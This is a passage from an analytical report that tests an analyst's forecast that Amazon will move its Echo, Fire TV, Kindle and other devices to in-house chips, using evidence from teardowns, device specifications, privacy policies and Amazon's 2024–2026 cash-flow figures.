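Amazon's agreement with Qualcomm, announced in September, is for data centres. Lilly (2026), in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips*, reported that Amazon had committed to buying up to $60 billion of hardware through 2036. The companies will develop custom chips for running AI models and optical links that carry data between AWS servers at 1.6 terabits per second, neither of which has any use in Echo. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Alchip* (2026) also describes the work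 as for AWS, and presents the deal as leaving more at stake for Alchip and MediaTek, which compete for similar data-centre contracts.

The deal does not settle whether Amazon will keep buying Qualcomm processors for its devices, as Panay reportedly indicated in July, because Amazon could drop Qualcomm's chips from its speakers and still spend billions with the company on servers. The deal does give Alchip a new rival for Amazon's custom-chip work, and Qualcomm knows far more than Alchip about making processors for small battery-powered products.

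The agreement with Synopsys is harder to classify. Synopsys sells chip-design software and licenses ready-made design blocks. On 2 October, *Amazon and Synopsys ink multi-year billion-dollar deal in multi-year IP agreement* (Martindale, 2026) reported a licensing deal worth at least a billion dollars to speed up Amazon's design of AI chips. Synopsys will in turn use AWS computing and Amazon's Bedrock service to run AI agents.

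"AI chips" most naturally means Trainium and related chips, and a sum that large would be difficult to justify for speakers and e-readers. But Amazon also calls its Echo chips AI chips, and a Fire TV processor needs many of the blocks that Synopsys licenses, so a company-wide licence could cover both Trainium and device chips. The announced purpose doesn't show that it does, so the agreement isn't evidence for the plan Kuo described. If the licence does cover devices, each additional chip would be somewhat cheaper for Amazon to design.

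### Which claims have support outside Kuo's report

Android Authority, Tom's Guide, 许 and Eastmoney all relied on Kuo's findings, so their agreement doesn't make the details more reliable. There is fairly little independent evidence.

| Kuo's claim | Evidence that doesn't come from Kuo | What rests on Kuo alone |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon will use its own processors across its devices | Panay's statement and the Echo devices on sale show that it already does so in some products | The extension to Kindle, Ring and Blink |
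| It will work as it does on Trainium | Amazon does use outside design firms for Trainium | The use of the same arrangement for device chips |
| Alchip will do the back-end design and testing | Alchip works on Trainium, and Amazon has bought its shares twice | The device contract, and Alchip's place as sole partner |
| The change will start in 2027 | None | The date |
| Amazon will need about 40 million chips a year after full conversion | Amazon's counts of Alexa devices make the size believable | The figure, and the full conversion it assumes |

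Of the claims that rest on Kuo alone, the Alchip contract is the most credible, because it is the sort of fact his sources would know and Alchip is an obvious choice for Amazon. The 2027 start is reasonably credible for the first product or two, though the iPhone modem shows how far a real project can slip. Full conversion is the least certain, because it depends on decisions Amazon may not have made yet about products whose chips nobody has begun to design.

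## The Amazon-designed chips already on sale

Amazon has sold devices with Amazon-branded chips since 2020, and the AZ series is in its third generation. How much the 2027 plan would differ from these chips depends partly on whether Amazon designed them in full or added one block to a supplier's SoC.

Amazon could call a chip "custom" in either case, so its announcements need checking. In a teardown, engineers take a device apart and identify its components. The printing on a chip isn't always enough to identify it, because manufacturers often print whatever name the customer wants, so specialist labs also open the package and examine the silicon inside. Amazon publishes specifications that tell Fire TV app developers which processor their software will run on. Regulators' certification records and import papers sometimes reveal a chip before a product goes on sale.

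### AZ1: a module built with MediaTek

Amazon introduced the AZ1 Neural Edge processor, which it developed with MediaTek, in September 2020. Jonnalagadda, in *Amazon's AZ1 Neural Edge processor makes Alexa even faster*, quotes Amazon's description of it as an "all-new silicon module that's purpose-built for accelerating machine learning applications". That sounds like one block of an SoC, because the description doesn't cover the other parts a speaker needs, such as general processor cores to run its operating system, a memory controller and audio circuits.

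For the first time, an Echo could recognise speech on the device itself, and Amazon promised faster answers to common requests such as turning off the lights. Faulkner's article *Amazon's AZ1 Neural Edge processor will make Alexa voice commands even faster* reports that Amazon put AZ1 in the Echo, the Echo Show 10 and three versions of the small Echo Dot, but that only the Echo and the Show 10 had enough memory for on-device speech recognition. The Dots may have used the module for smaller jobs. A plausible reason for including it is that Amazon and MediaTek had made a single chip for the whole range, and designing a second version without the module would have cost more than it saved.

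Neither Jonnalagadda nor Faulkner gives a core count or manufacturing process for AZ1. Amazon and MediaTek also have not disclosed how they divided the design work, though the word "module" and MediaTek's involvement suggest that Amazon did the smaller share.

### AZ2: one name on two suppliers' chips

The evidence about AZ2 is much better. Amazon announced the chip in September 2021 for the Echo Show 15, a large kitchen display, and called it a "machine learning (ML) inference engine with a quad-core scalable architecture". It could perform 22 times as many operations per second as the previous generation and analyse camera images while recognising speech.

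In the British version of the announcement, Amazon called the architecture "custom designed" and said it let the device perform image analysis that had once required the cloud.

The main chip in the Echo Show 15, however, came from Amlogic. Amazon's Fire TV developer site lists the display's processor as an "Amlogic POP1 processor". Electronics360, which published part of a TechInsights teardown, also names Amlogic and lists eight processor cores, although Amazon had described AZ2 as quad-core. The simplest explanation is that the Amlogic chip has eight general-purpose cores and also contains an AI accelerator made up of the four cores Amazon mentioned.

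Amazon used a close relative of this chip, the POP1-G, in the 2022 Fire TV Cube. CNX Software's *Amlogic POP1-G octa-core Cortex-A73/A53 processor shows up* describes it as almost the same as the A311D2, an Amlogic chip also used in a small hobbyist computer. The POP1-G's eight processor cores and graphics are standard Arm designs. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Amazon Fire TV Cube GA5Z9L* reports that the silicon measures 10.83 by 7.56 mm, or about 82 square millimetres, and is made on a 12-nanometre process. "12-nanometre" is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology that was already several generations old in 2022. If the Echo Show 15's POP1 is built the same way, Amlogic supplied most of the chip and Amazon contributed the accelerator.

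The third-generation Echo Show 5, from 2023, also has a chip marketed as AZ2, but this one is a six-core MediaTek processor made in cooperation with Amazon, according to TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Amazon Echo Show 5 H97N6S Smart Display*. So AZ2 can't be the name of a single SoC. It probably refers to an accelerator design that Amazon can have built into different suppliers' chips, and "scalable" may mean that cheaper devices get fewer accelerator cores. *Echo Dot 5th Gen Smart Speaker Teardown* identifies an AZ2 in the fifth-generation Echo Dot too, but it is not established who made the rest of that chip.

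Amlogic and MediaTek are competitors, so neither would probably give the other its own accelerator design. This makes it more believable that the accelerator was Amazon's. Amazon also gained some bargaining power, because it could change suppliers and keep using much of the AI software it had written for AZ2.

AZ2 looks like a supplier's chip adapted for Amazon, which makes it more likely that Kuo counts the AZ chips as bought from outside.

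### AZ3 and AZ3 Pro: the maker is undisclosed

Amazon announced its current chips, the AZ3 and AZ3 Pro, on 30 September 2025. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon revamps Echo devices with AI* (2025) describes them as custom-designed, with a "brand new AI Accelerator". The Echo Dot Max uses the AZ3, and the Echo Studio, Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11 use the AZ3 Pro. Amazon planned to ship the speakers from 29 October (Brecher, *Amazon unveils Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio*, 2025) and the displays from 12 November (Brecher, *Amazon Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11 launch with better displays*, 2025).

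The standard AZ3 mainly processes sound, helping a speaker detect its wake word and recognize when someone is talking to it. AZ3 Pro can also run language models and vision transformers, a type of neural network that interprets images, according to Futurum Group. Both chips support Omnisense, Amazon's system for combining signals from cameras, microphones, ultrasound and Wi-Fi to detect events such as someone entering the room.

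None of this launch coverage specifies the number of processor cores, the manufacturing process, the accelerator's capacity or a design partner. The accounts also differ on what "AZ3 Pro" refers to. Brecher calls it an AI accelerator that Amazon developed in-house, whereas TechCentral.ie and Futurum Group describe a chip that contains an accelerator. If Brecher's wording is exact, another company could have supplied the rest of the chip, as Amlogic apparently did for the Echo Show 15.

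Amazon's use of "custom" doesn't settle the matter, since it also called AZ2 "custom designed". Calling AZ3 a chip rather than an inference engine is a slightly stronger claim, but marketing departments don't choose words with this distinction in mind. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Amazon Echo Show 8 3rd Gen R855D6* found the POP1-R, another member of the Amlogic family, in the previous Echo Show 8. Amlogic would therefore be an obvious candidate for Amazon's partner on AZ3 Pro, but this is a guess, and Amazon could have replaced it in the newer model.

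A teardown could answer much of this, but no public teardown appears to have identified the maker of an AZ3 chip, even though the first devices have been on sale for more than a year. TechInsights sells its full reports to subscribers, so some people in the industry may already know.

Amazon says that the AZ3 in the October 2026 Echo Dot has "a new AI Accelerator" for detecting conversation and filtering out background noise, but it also called the accelerator in the 2025 AZ3 new. Amazon may have revised the chip without renaming it. More likely, the accelerator is new to the Dot, because the fifth-generation Dot had an AZ2.

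### Fire TV: no AZ3 in any identified chip

Tolomia reports that Panay included Fire TV among the products with Amazon silicon, but Amazon's specifications don't obviously support his claim. Amazon's *Device Specifications* lists the same processor, "AML T963D4Z", for the 2026 Ember Artline television and for the 2025 Omni QLED, 2-Series and 4-Series. "AML" is Amlogic's abbreviation. The chip has four standard Arm cores and is used in both the basic 2-Series, which has a 1366-by-768 screen, and the 4K models, so Amazon already benefits from sharing one chip among several products without owning the design.

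The streaming sticks mostly use MediaTek processors. Amazon lists the MT8696T for the 2023 Fire TV Stick 4K Max and the MT8695D for the 2024 Stick HD. The Fire TV Stick 4K Select, launched in 2025, has an MT8698, according to CNX Software's *Linux-based Vega OS replaces Android-based Fire OS in Amazon Fire TV Stick* (2025). Amazon released the Select at about the same time as AZ3 and gave it a new Amazon operating system, but still bought its processor from MediaTek. The processor in the third-generation Fire TV Stick 4K, another current model, is unconfirmed.

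None of the Fire TV players and televisions with an identified chip has an AZ3. Panay may still have been right in a narrower sense. Amazon lists the Echo Show 15, which has an AZ2, among its Fire TV devices because it runs Fire TV software. He could also have meant an Amazon accelerator inside a supplier's chip. The developer entry for the Echo Show 15 lists only Amlogic, not the AZ2, so an Amlogic or MediaTek label elsewhere in the specifications doesn't rule out an Amazon-designed block. But such a label makes it unlikely that Amazon already owns the whole chip, as Kuo forecasts it will.

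Fire TV sets made by other companies complicate the comparison with 2027. Amazon's specifications list a MediaTek MT9026 processor in sets from TCL and Xiaomi. Those manufacturers presumably buy their own processors, so Amazon could switch every Fire TV product it makes to its own chips without changing theirs.

### The devices Amazon launched in October 2026

Amazon replaced much of its range in October 2026, three months after Panay's interview. The most expensive new tablet, the Alexa Tablet 12 Pro, is the clearest example of a device with a chip bought from another company. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) mentions only a "4nm 8-core chip" and doesn't name the manufacturer. *Amazon Alexa Tablet 12 Pro startet für 499€* (Brecher) identifies it as MediaTek's Dimensity 8400, with eight Arm Cortex-A725 cores at up to 3.25 GHz. *Amazon Alexa Tablet 12 Pro im Test* (Hüber),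 a hands-on review from November, names the same chip and places it in the upper mid-range.

MediaTek developed the Dimensity 8400 for phones, so phone makers share its design cost with Amazon. Hüber gives Panay, Amazon's devices chief, much of the credit for the change of direction in the company's tablets, so even a product he cared about went on sale with a MediaTek processor.

The evidence about the processor in the smaller Alexa Tablet 11 is weaker. Before the launch, Notebookcheck relayed a report that the US Federal Communications Commission had certified an Amazon tablet, model number TR24E7. Import papers listed a 6-nanometre MediaTek MT8189 chip for it. The report described the tablet as a second Fire Max 11. Amazon dropped the Fire brand from its new tablets, so the device may have become the Alexa Tablet 11, but that is unconfirmed. The processor in the Alexa Tablet 8 has not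 been established.

In *Amazon introduces a completely redesigned Kindle family*, Keith (2026) focuses on the new Kindles' screens and cases. He says the basic model opens books 30% faster than the previous one. A new processor could explain that, but so could faster storage or better software. It is unclear who designed the processor.

A teardown of the Echo Show 16 would show whether it uses an Amazon-designed chip. Rao (2026) reports in *Amazon's new Echo Show 16 is a smart display and Fire TV* that Amazon calls the device its most powerful smart display yet, and that it may not be available until the second half of December. The device has Fire TV built in, so if it contains an AZ3 Pro, Amazon would have an AZ3 chip in a product that handles copy-protected streaming video, one of the main demands on a Fire TV Stick's processor. If it has an Amlogic chip instead, Amazon will have kept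 a supplier's processor in one of its most prominent Echo devices.

The table covers the October launches, along with other products that matter for Kuo's forecast.

| Device | Main chip | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot (2026) | AZ3 | Amazon; any partner is undisclosed |
| Echo Studio with Home Camera | Probably AZ3 Pro, as in the 2025 Echo Studio | Amazon, if so; any partner is undisclosed |
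| Echo Show 16, Echo Time, Alexa Photo Frame | Not established | Not established |
| Alexa Tablet 12 Pro | Dimensity 8400 | MediaTek |
| Alexa Tablet 11 | Possibly MT8189 | MediaTek, if so |
| Alexa Tablet 8 | Not established | Not established |
| Kindle, Kindle Paperwhite, Kindle Colorsoft (2026) | Not established | Not established |
| Ember Artline television (2026) | T963D4Z | Amlogic |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Select (2025) | MT8698 | MediaTek |
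| Fire TV Cube (2022) | POP1-G | Amlogic; any Amazon share is undisclosed |
| Ring and Blink cameras | Not established | Not established |

The products with blank entries may still contain Amazon chips. Blink grew out of a chip company, so its cameras could contain a non-AZ processor designed by a business that Amazon now owns. It isn't clear whether the current models do.

### The starting point for 2027

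As of the end of 2026, Amazon's AZ3 chips are confirmed only in Echo devices, and another company may have designed part of them. Fire TV devices whose chip is known use Amlogic or MediaTek processors, except for the Echo displays that include Fire TV software. The leading tablet uses a MediaTek processor. It isn't clear from public evidence whether Kindle, Ring and Blink devices use chips designed by Amazon or by other companies.

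A change would be easiest to see in Fire TV, because Amazon normally lists the processor for app developers. A new stick listed with an Amazon part number instead of a MediaTek one would be good evidence for Kuo's forecast. Confirming a change in a Kindle or a Ring doorbell would probably require a teardown or an announcement from Amazon.

A switch to chips Amazon owns outright will be hardest to detect in the Echo, because its newest speakers already use chips with the AZ name. Amazon could replace a supplier's adapted chip with its own and call the new one AZ4. To tell the difference, engineers would have to open a 2027 Echo and compare its chip with an AZ3, and someone would first have to publish who made the AZ3.

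## What the chips do on the device and what still runs in the cloud

An Echo with an AZ3 chip does much of its own listening, but Amazon's data centres still do nearly all the work of understanding and answering requests. The AZ3 chips "process AI workloads locally", as Tolomia reports, but the AI most people notice in Alexa+ is the part that holds a conversation, which runs on servers.

### One request, step by step

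Suppose someone at a stove, with the radio on, asks an Echo Dot Max what to use instead of buttermilk.

| Step | Where it runs on an AZ3 or AZ3 Pro Echo |
|---|---|
| Picking up the voice and removing noise | On the Echo |
| Detecting the wake word | On the Echo, with a second check on Amazon's servers |
| Deciding whether later speech is addressed to Alexa | On the Echo, at least in part |
| Turning speech into text | Amazon's servers |
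| Working out the request and composing an answer | Amazon's servers |
| Carrying out an action, such as a booking | Amazon's servers |
| Replying aloud | Servers produce the reply and the Echo plays it |

An Echo's microphones pick up the user's voice along with background noise, such as a radio or an extractor fan, and any music the Echo is playing. The chip uses a technique called beamforming, which delays the signals from different microphones by tiny amounts so that sound from the user's direction adds up and sound from elsewhere partly cancels out. It can also subtract the music, because it has a copy of what the Echo is playing. In Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), Rausch, who runs Alexa and Echo at Amazon, said this processing matters more now because people talk to Alexa+ two to three times as much. Someone who cooks with its help for 45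 minutes will often be facing away from the Echo.

A small neural network continuously checks the cleaned-up sound for the acoustic pattern of the wake word. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the Echo by default sends no audio until it finds a match or someone presses a button. It then streams audio to Amazon, starting a fraction of a second before the wake word. Amazon's servers recheck the audio with more computing power and end the stream if they don't find the wake word. A false match on the device can therefore still send Amazon a snippet of household conversation.

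The cook may then ask "and how much lemon juice?" without saying "Alexa" again. Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which allows this on compatible devices. The Echo then has to tell a follow-up question from a remark to someone else in the room, and Amazon admits that Alexa sometimes gets this wrong. Conversation detection is one of the few jobs that Amazon specifically assigns to the AZ3. On some Echo Show displays, a person in view of the camera and facing the screen can also interrupt Alexa.

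Most of the local work ends when the device sends the recording to Amazon's servers, which transcribe it. An AZ3 may also do some speech recognition, as the AZ1 did in 2020, and AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant* mentions "advanced speech, audio, and visual processing" on the newest devices. The recording goes to Amazon either way. Some Echo models can carry out a few commands without an internet connection, such as switching on a light, but they upload the recording when the connection returns.

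On the servers, a routing system picks a model for each request, balancing speed against accuracy. When Amazon introduced Alexa+, it said the choices included its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Rausch told Automated that by June 2026 there were more than 70 models, and that Amazon's own handled most of the traffic. The buttermilk question needs only an answer, but to book a restaurant and text a friend about it, Alexa+ has to send a series of instructions to other companies' systems. Amazon organises this work into "experts", its term for groups of systems and instructions that carry out requests.

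Alexa+ also works in a web browser and a phone app, neither of which needs an AZ3. Devices with AZ3-series chips can also run the original Alexa. The Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio did so when Amazon (2026) launched them in India in May, because Alexa+ wasn't yet available there.

### Why the language model stays on a server

Futurum Group took the AZ3 Pro's support for language models to mean that an Echo could interpret complex speech and images without always relying on the cloud. But Amazon's September 2025 announcement didn't name any language model that runs on the device or give a model's size, and it described the accelerator as designed for "AI edge models of the future". At least some of the chip's capacity seems to be intended for later use.

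Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model on a cheap device. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Take an illustrative model with three billion of them, small by current standards, and store each in 4 bits:

3 billion × 4 bits = 12 billion bits = 1.5 GB

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the chip has to read nearly all the parameters from memory. If the memory can deliver 10 GB a second, the limit is:

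10 GB/s ÷ 1.5 GB per token ≈ 6.7 tokens a second

The rate of 6.7 tokens a second is a ceiling, and the operating system and audio software need the same memory. People speak at roughly three or four tokens a second, so the model could keep up with speech at that rate, but it first has to process the question, its instructions and the earlier conversation.

An AI accelerator would help with that first stage, because the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to many words of the prompt. It helps much less while the model is writing, when the chip spends most of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Faster memory would let the model write faster, but it would add to the cost of a speaker that sells for $99.99.

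Speeds measured on cheap hardware were below the ceiling. In *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices*, Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues (2026) ran 25 small models on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, and 24 of them on the faster Raspberry Pi 5. Models with three billion parameters took up about 2 GB, somewhat more than in the example. They produced 1.3 to 1.5 tokens a second on the older board and 3.3 to 5.2 on the newer one. At the lower speeds, Alexa would generate words more slowly than it speaks them.

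Smaller models are faster but do worse on knowledge tests. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, generated 14.3 tokens a second on the Pi 5, and *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (2025) recorded about 15 on the same type of board. Lamouille and colleagues found that TinyLlama scored 21.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, was nearly as fast and scored 42.3%. Human experts average about 89% on the full version of the test.

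Granite4 Tiny Hybrid partly avoids the speed limit by using only some of its seven billion parameters for each token. It reached 6.4 tokens a second on the Pi 5, but it still needs 4.2 GB of memory to hold the whole model.

The boards are only a rough match for an Echo. They had 8 GB of memory, probably much more than a cheap speaker has, and ran the models on general-purpose processor cores without an AI accelerator. Amazon doesn't appear to have published the memory size or bandwidth of any AZ3 device, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for an Echo.

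The local jobs are far smaller. A wake-word network with one million parameters, again an illustrative figure, would take 1 MB at 8 bits per parameter. It could fit in the chip's own memory and run many times a second. Amazon pays for every answer its servers produce, so it has a reason to move more small jobs like this onto the device. Moving a model that can discuss recipes and book restaurants would be a much bigger step.

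### Omnisense

Amazon says the Omnisense sensor system on the Echo Show 8 and 11 uses a 13-megapixel camera, audio, ultrasound, Wi-Fi and an accelerometer. The speakers without cameras use the other signals, and Amazon said at the Indian launch that these speakers can also measure temperature.

For ultrasound, the Echo plays a sound too high for people to hear and its microphones pick up the reflections, which change when someone moves. In Amazon's *The science behind ultrasonic motion sensing for Echo*, the company explains that it chose ultrasound because it works in the dark and, unlike radio waves, doesn't pass through plasterboard. A person in the next room is therefore less likely to set it off. Some devices notice only large movements such as walking, while others can detect someone sitting still and reading, according to Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?*

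Wi-Fi sensing works because a body also disturbs radio signals. A Wi-Fi receiver constantly measures how the signal has changed on its way across the room, and software can look for changes that suggest a person. Wi-Fi passes through walls more easily than ultrasound, so combining the two could help an Echo judge whether someone is in the room or only nearby. The camera can also recognise individual people who have registered their faces.

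In TechRadar's *The vision for these products is really that they are purpose-built*, Rausch gives the example of turning on the lights when anyone enters the kitchen. The Echo analyses the reflected sound on the device and sends no audio to Amazon. According to Amazon's FAQs, it does send a signal that someone is present, so that Alexa can run the routine from the cloud.

Echo devices had ultrasonic motion detection years before the AZ3 existed, so that part of Omnisense doesn't depend on the new chip. The AZ3 and AZ3 Pro may make it practical to analyse data from more sensors at once, particularly the camera. Amazon doesn't appear to have said which features need the new chips or how often Omnisense is wrong.

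### Performance claims and tests

Amazon's most specific claim is that the AZ3 improves Alexa's ability to detect the wake word "by over 50%". Amazon's announcement gives no baseline, and Futurum Group describes it only as "older Echo models". For the Indian launch, Amazon claimed "nearly 50%". The lower figure could reflect a different comparison device, different test recordings or more cautious wording.

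The claim can't mean that an Echo detects 50% more wake words in ordinary use. If an older model already caught 95 out of 100, the new one would have to catch more than 142 out of 100. Amazon may mean that the Echo misses half as many, which in this example would raise the total from 95 to about 97 or 98, a change an owner would barely notice. It may also mean 50% more in a hard test, such as a rise from 40 to 60 when the music is loud, which an owner would certainly notice.

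Lowering a wake-word detector's threshold helps it catch more genuine requests but also causes more false alarms, such as responding to "Alex" on the television. Amazon gives no figure for false alarms. It also credits the improvement partly to better microphones, so how much the chip contributed is unknown.

In 2020, Amazon said the AZ1 processed speech twice as fast with 85% less memory and took hundreds of milliseconds off each response, according to Jonnalagadda, who did not name the comparison chip. For the AZ3, Amazon promised "fast performance" but gave no time in milliseconds.

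Reviewers disagree about the result. T3's *Echo Dot Max review* found Alexa "a bit slower" and said it misunderstood requests much more than on earlier models. TechRadar's *Echo Dot Max review* lists faster processing among the promised upgrades and concludes that they broadly "all pay off", while What Hi-Fi?'s *Amazon Echo Dot Max review* praises a responsive assistant. These are impressions, and a slow answer could have come from the home Wi-Fi or Amazon's servers. T3 also tested the speaker with the original Alexa, before Alexa+ reached the UK.

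The test site RTINGS's comparison, *Amazon Echo Gen 4 vs Echo Dot Max*, found the 2020 Echo, which has an AZ1, louder and stronger in the bass than the Dot Max, with "little to choose" between them otherwise. This suggests that the new chip didn't transform the product, although a general speaker review isn't designed to detect a speed gain of a few hundred milliseconds.

No independent lab appears to have published a timed test of an AZ3 device, or counts of missed wake words and false alarms. A fair test would play the same recordings to a Dot Max and a fifth-generation Dot in the same room, with and without background noise. It would time the wake-up separately from the answer, because most of the wait for an answer depends on the servers.

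### What local processing protects

Futurum Group describes Omnisense as a "local-first approach" that helps protect privacy. Whether it does depends on what data still leaves the house. By default, ordinary conversation before the wake word stays on the Echo, so local detection keeps that conversation private. Amazon also says that an Echo Show processes hand gestures without sending images to the cloud. With presence detection, the raw sound stays at home, but Amazon still learns that someone was in the room. The request itself goes to Amazon as a recording, even if the chip has cleaned up the audio first.

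Amazon used to offer a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" that gave users more privacy. The Echo turned speech into text itself and sent Amazon only the transcript, as TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices* explains. Amazon didn't receive the user's voice or any background sounds.

Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025. It had worked on only three models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in English in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. The Dot is an odd inclusion, since coverage in 2020 said Dots didn't have enough memory for on-device speech recognition. Amazon may have made the software fit later, or the outlets may have confused the Dot with the larger Echo of the same generation.

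Amazon told SecurityWeek that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting. In an email quoted in Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings*, the company said it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". That explains why requests have to reach a server but not why the audio does, since a language model can work from a transcript. Rausch later suggested a possible reason when he told Automated that Alexa interprets not only words but also tone, rhythm and intonation, which a transcript leaves out. Amazon may also have decided that too few people used the setting to make it worth maintaining.

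Critics objected to the loss of choice. In *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*, Reid (2025) linked the change to Amazon's effort to make its speakers profitable and pointed out that people who don't let Amazon save their recordings lose personalised features. The headline overstates the change, because speech before the wake word still stays on the device by default, and most Echo models had never offered the setting. In *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, Jackson (2025) reported that Amazon had confirmed its data centres would process all recordings from the affected devices.

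Amazon moved anyone still using the old setting to "Don't save recordings", under which it deletes the audio after processing. Malwarebytes asked whether that promise was enough. There is some basis for doubt, because in 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings and undermined parents' requests to delete them.

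Amazon's current rules for Alexa recordings are in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Customers can delete recordings themselves, have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save them. If they choose not to save them, Alexa can no longer recognise people by voice, and Amazon still keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. The company uses Alexa conversations to train its models, and people review what it calls "an extremely small sample". Customers can restrict the use of their voice recordings for this, but Amazon may keep a system it has already trained on data they later delete.

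These protections depend on Amazon's rules and the customer's settings and would be the same with a MediaTek chip. When Automated asked Rausch about the privacy of a more ambient Alexa, he talked about letting people see and delete their data and didn't mention on-device processing. The surest protection on an Echo is the button that cuts power to the microphones, which also turns off presence detection.

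For Ring and Blink cameras, privacy depends on whether the video leaves the house. A chip in the camera could tell a person from a passing car and avoid uploading clips of the car. That would save bandwidth and battery, but it wouldn't keep a clip of a person private if the camera still uploaded it. Storing Blink clips on a drive at home gives the owner more privacy, provided that the analysis also happens at home.

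Amazon says Echo Show displays can present summaries of Ring footage, but doesn't say where it produces them. Some summaries require a subscription. Describing a video in words takes a fairly large model, so the work probably happens on servers. Owners of Ring cameras that support end-to-end encryption can test this by turning it on, which prevents Ring's servers from accessing the video. Any AI feature that then stops working probably relies on those servers to process the footage. An Amazon-designed chip in a 2027 doorbell would improve privacy only if Amazon also changed what the doorbell uploads.

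## What the financial records say about the motive and the savings

Kuo attributes the change to cost-cutting. He says AI data centres have used up Amazon's cash, so the company is spending less elsewhere, including on the processors in its devices. Amazon's published accounts are useful for checking the claim about cash, but much less so for the claim about devices, because Amazon doesn't report that business separately. Most of what outsiders know about losses in the devices business comes from leaked internal documents.

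### Amazon's cash flow

Free cash flow is the money a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon reports it over the latest 12 months, which evens out the effect of the holiday season.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9bn | $77.7bn | $38.2bn |
| March 2025 | $113.9bn | $88.0bn | $25.9bn |
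| December 2025 | $139.5bn | $128.3bn | $11.2bn |
| March 2026 | $148.5bn | $147.3bn | $1.2bn |
| June 2026 | $161.4bn | $169.0bn | −$7.6bn |
| September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn |

Kuo's report used the March 2026 figure. According to 许, Kuo put the fall over the previous year at about 95%, which matches the results Amazon (2026) published in April. The position got much worse after his report came out. Amazon attributes the latest outflow mainly to a $94.8 billion increase in net spending on property and equipment, most of it for AI.

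So Kuo is right that AI is using up Amazon's cash, but the company isn't in financial trouble. Its operations brought in 29% more cash in the year to September than in the year before, and it can borrow easily. Amazon's second-quarter results (2026) show that it raised $81.9 billion in long-term debt in the 12 months to June 2026, up from $0.7 billion in the previous 12 months. According to AsiaOne's *Amazon burns cash, Intel flags weak PC demand* (2026), data-centre spending is turning technology giants that once had little debt into major borrowers.

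Amazon's profits are a poor guide to how much cash it has. Its second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from a rise in the value of its stake in the AI company Anthropic. Amazon can't spend that gain on data centres unless it sells some of the stake.

Investors have noticed the outflow. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading in October. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors he still expected capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 and from the roughly $200 billion planned in February.

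There is also some evidence of cuts elsewhere. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon (2026) recorded $730 million in estimated severance costs and wrote off $610 million of assets, mostly related to physical stores. But it is still spending heavily on some projects outside AI. D'Innocenzio notes that the $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, and in April Amazon said it planned to buy the satellite company Globalstar.

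The timing is a bigger problem for Kuo's explanation. A new chip takes about two or three years to develop, so if the products go on sale in the first half of 2027, Amazon probably started work on their chip between early 2024 and mid-2025. Amazon's free cash flow was $38.2 billion in 2024. The cash shortage of 2026 can't have been the reason for starting that chip, although it could have led Amazon to extend the programme to more products. If 2027 is only when Amazon hands its first designs to Alchip, the dates fit Kuo's explanation better.

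The design costs also come years before the savings, so the programme would reduce Amazon's cash in 2026 and 2027, when it has the least to spare.

### Losses and price rises in the devices business

Amazon's devices business was losing money long before the AI boom. It lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, or about $5 billion a year, according to Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Amazon generally sold Echo speakers and other devices at or below cost, according to Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*. The devices team justified this by estimating what owners would later spend with Amazon, which it called "downstream impact".

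Business Insider described more recent internal documents in July and October 2026. Amazon forecast a gross loss of $612 million on devices for the year, against a target of $438 million, and blamed memory prices for the difference. A gross loss normally leaves out costs such as engineers' pay, so the forecast can't be compared with the older loss figure of $5 billion a year and doesn't show that the business has nearly stopped losing money. The documents also put the cloud costs of Alexa+ at about $1.7 billion.

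In August 2026 Amazon raised the prices of many of its devices overnight. *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* (Herrera, 2026) lists the changes.

| Device | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | $49.99 | $79.99 | 60% |
| Echo Show 11 | $219.99 | $249.99 | 14% |
| Kindle (16 GB) | $109.99 | $149.99 | 36% |
| Kindle Paperwhite (16 GB) | $159.99 | $199.99 | 25% |
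| Fire TV Stick HD | $34.99 | $39.99 | 14% |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | $59.99 | $84.99 | 42% |

Amazon told Herrera that the whole industry faced "significant increases in memory and storage component costs" and that it had absorbed them for as long as it could. AI companies need so much memory for their data centres that they have created a shortage. Apple, Microsoft and Dell have raised prices too.

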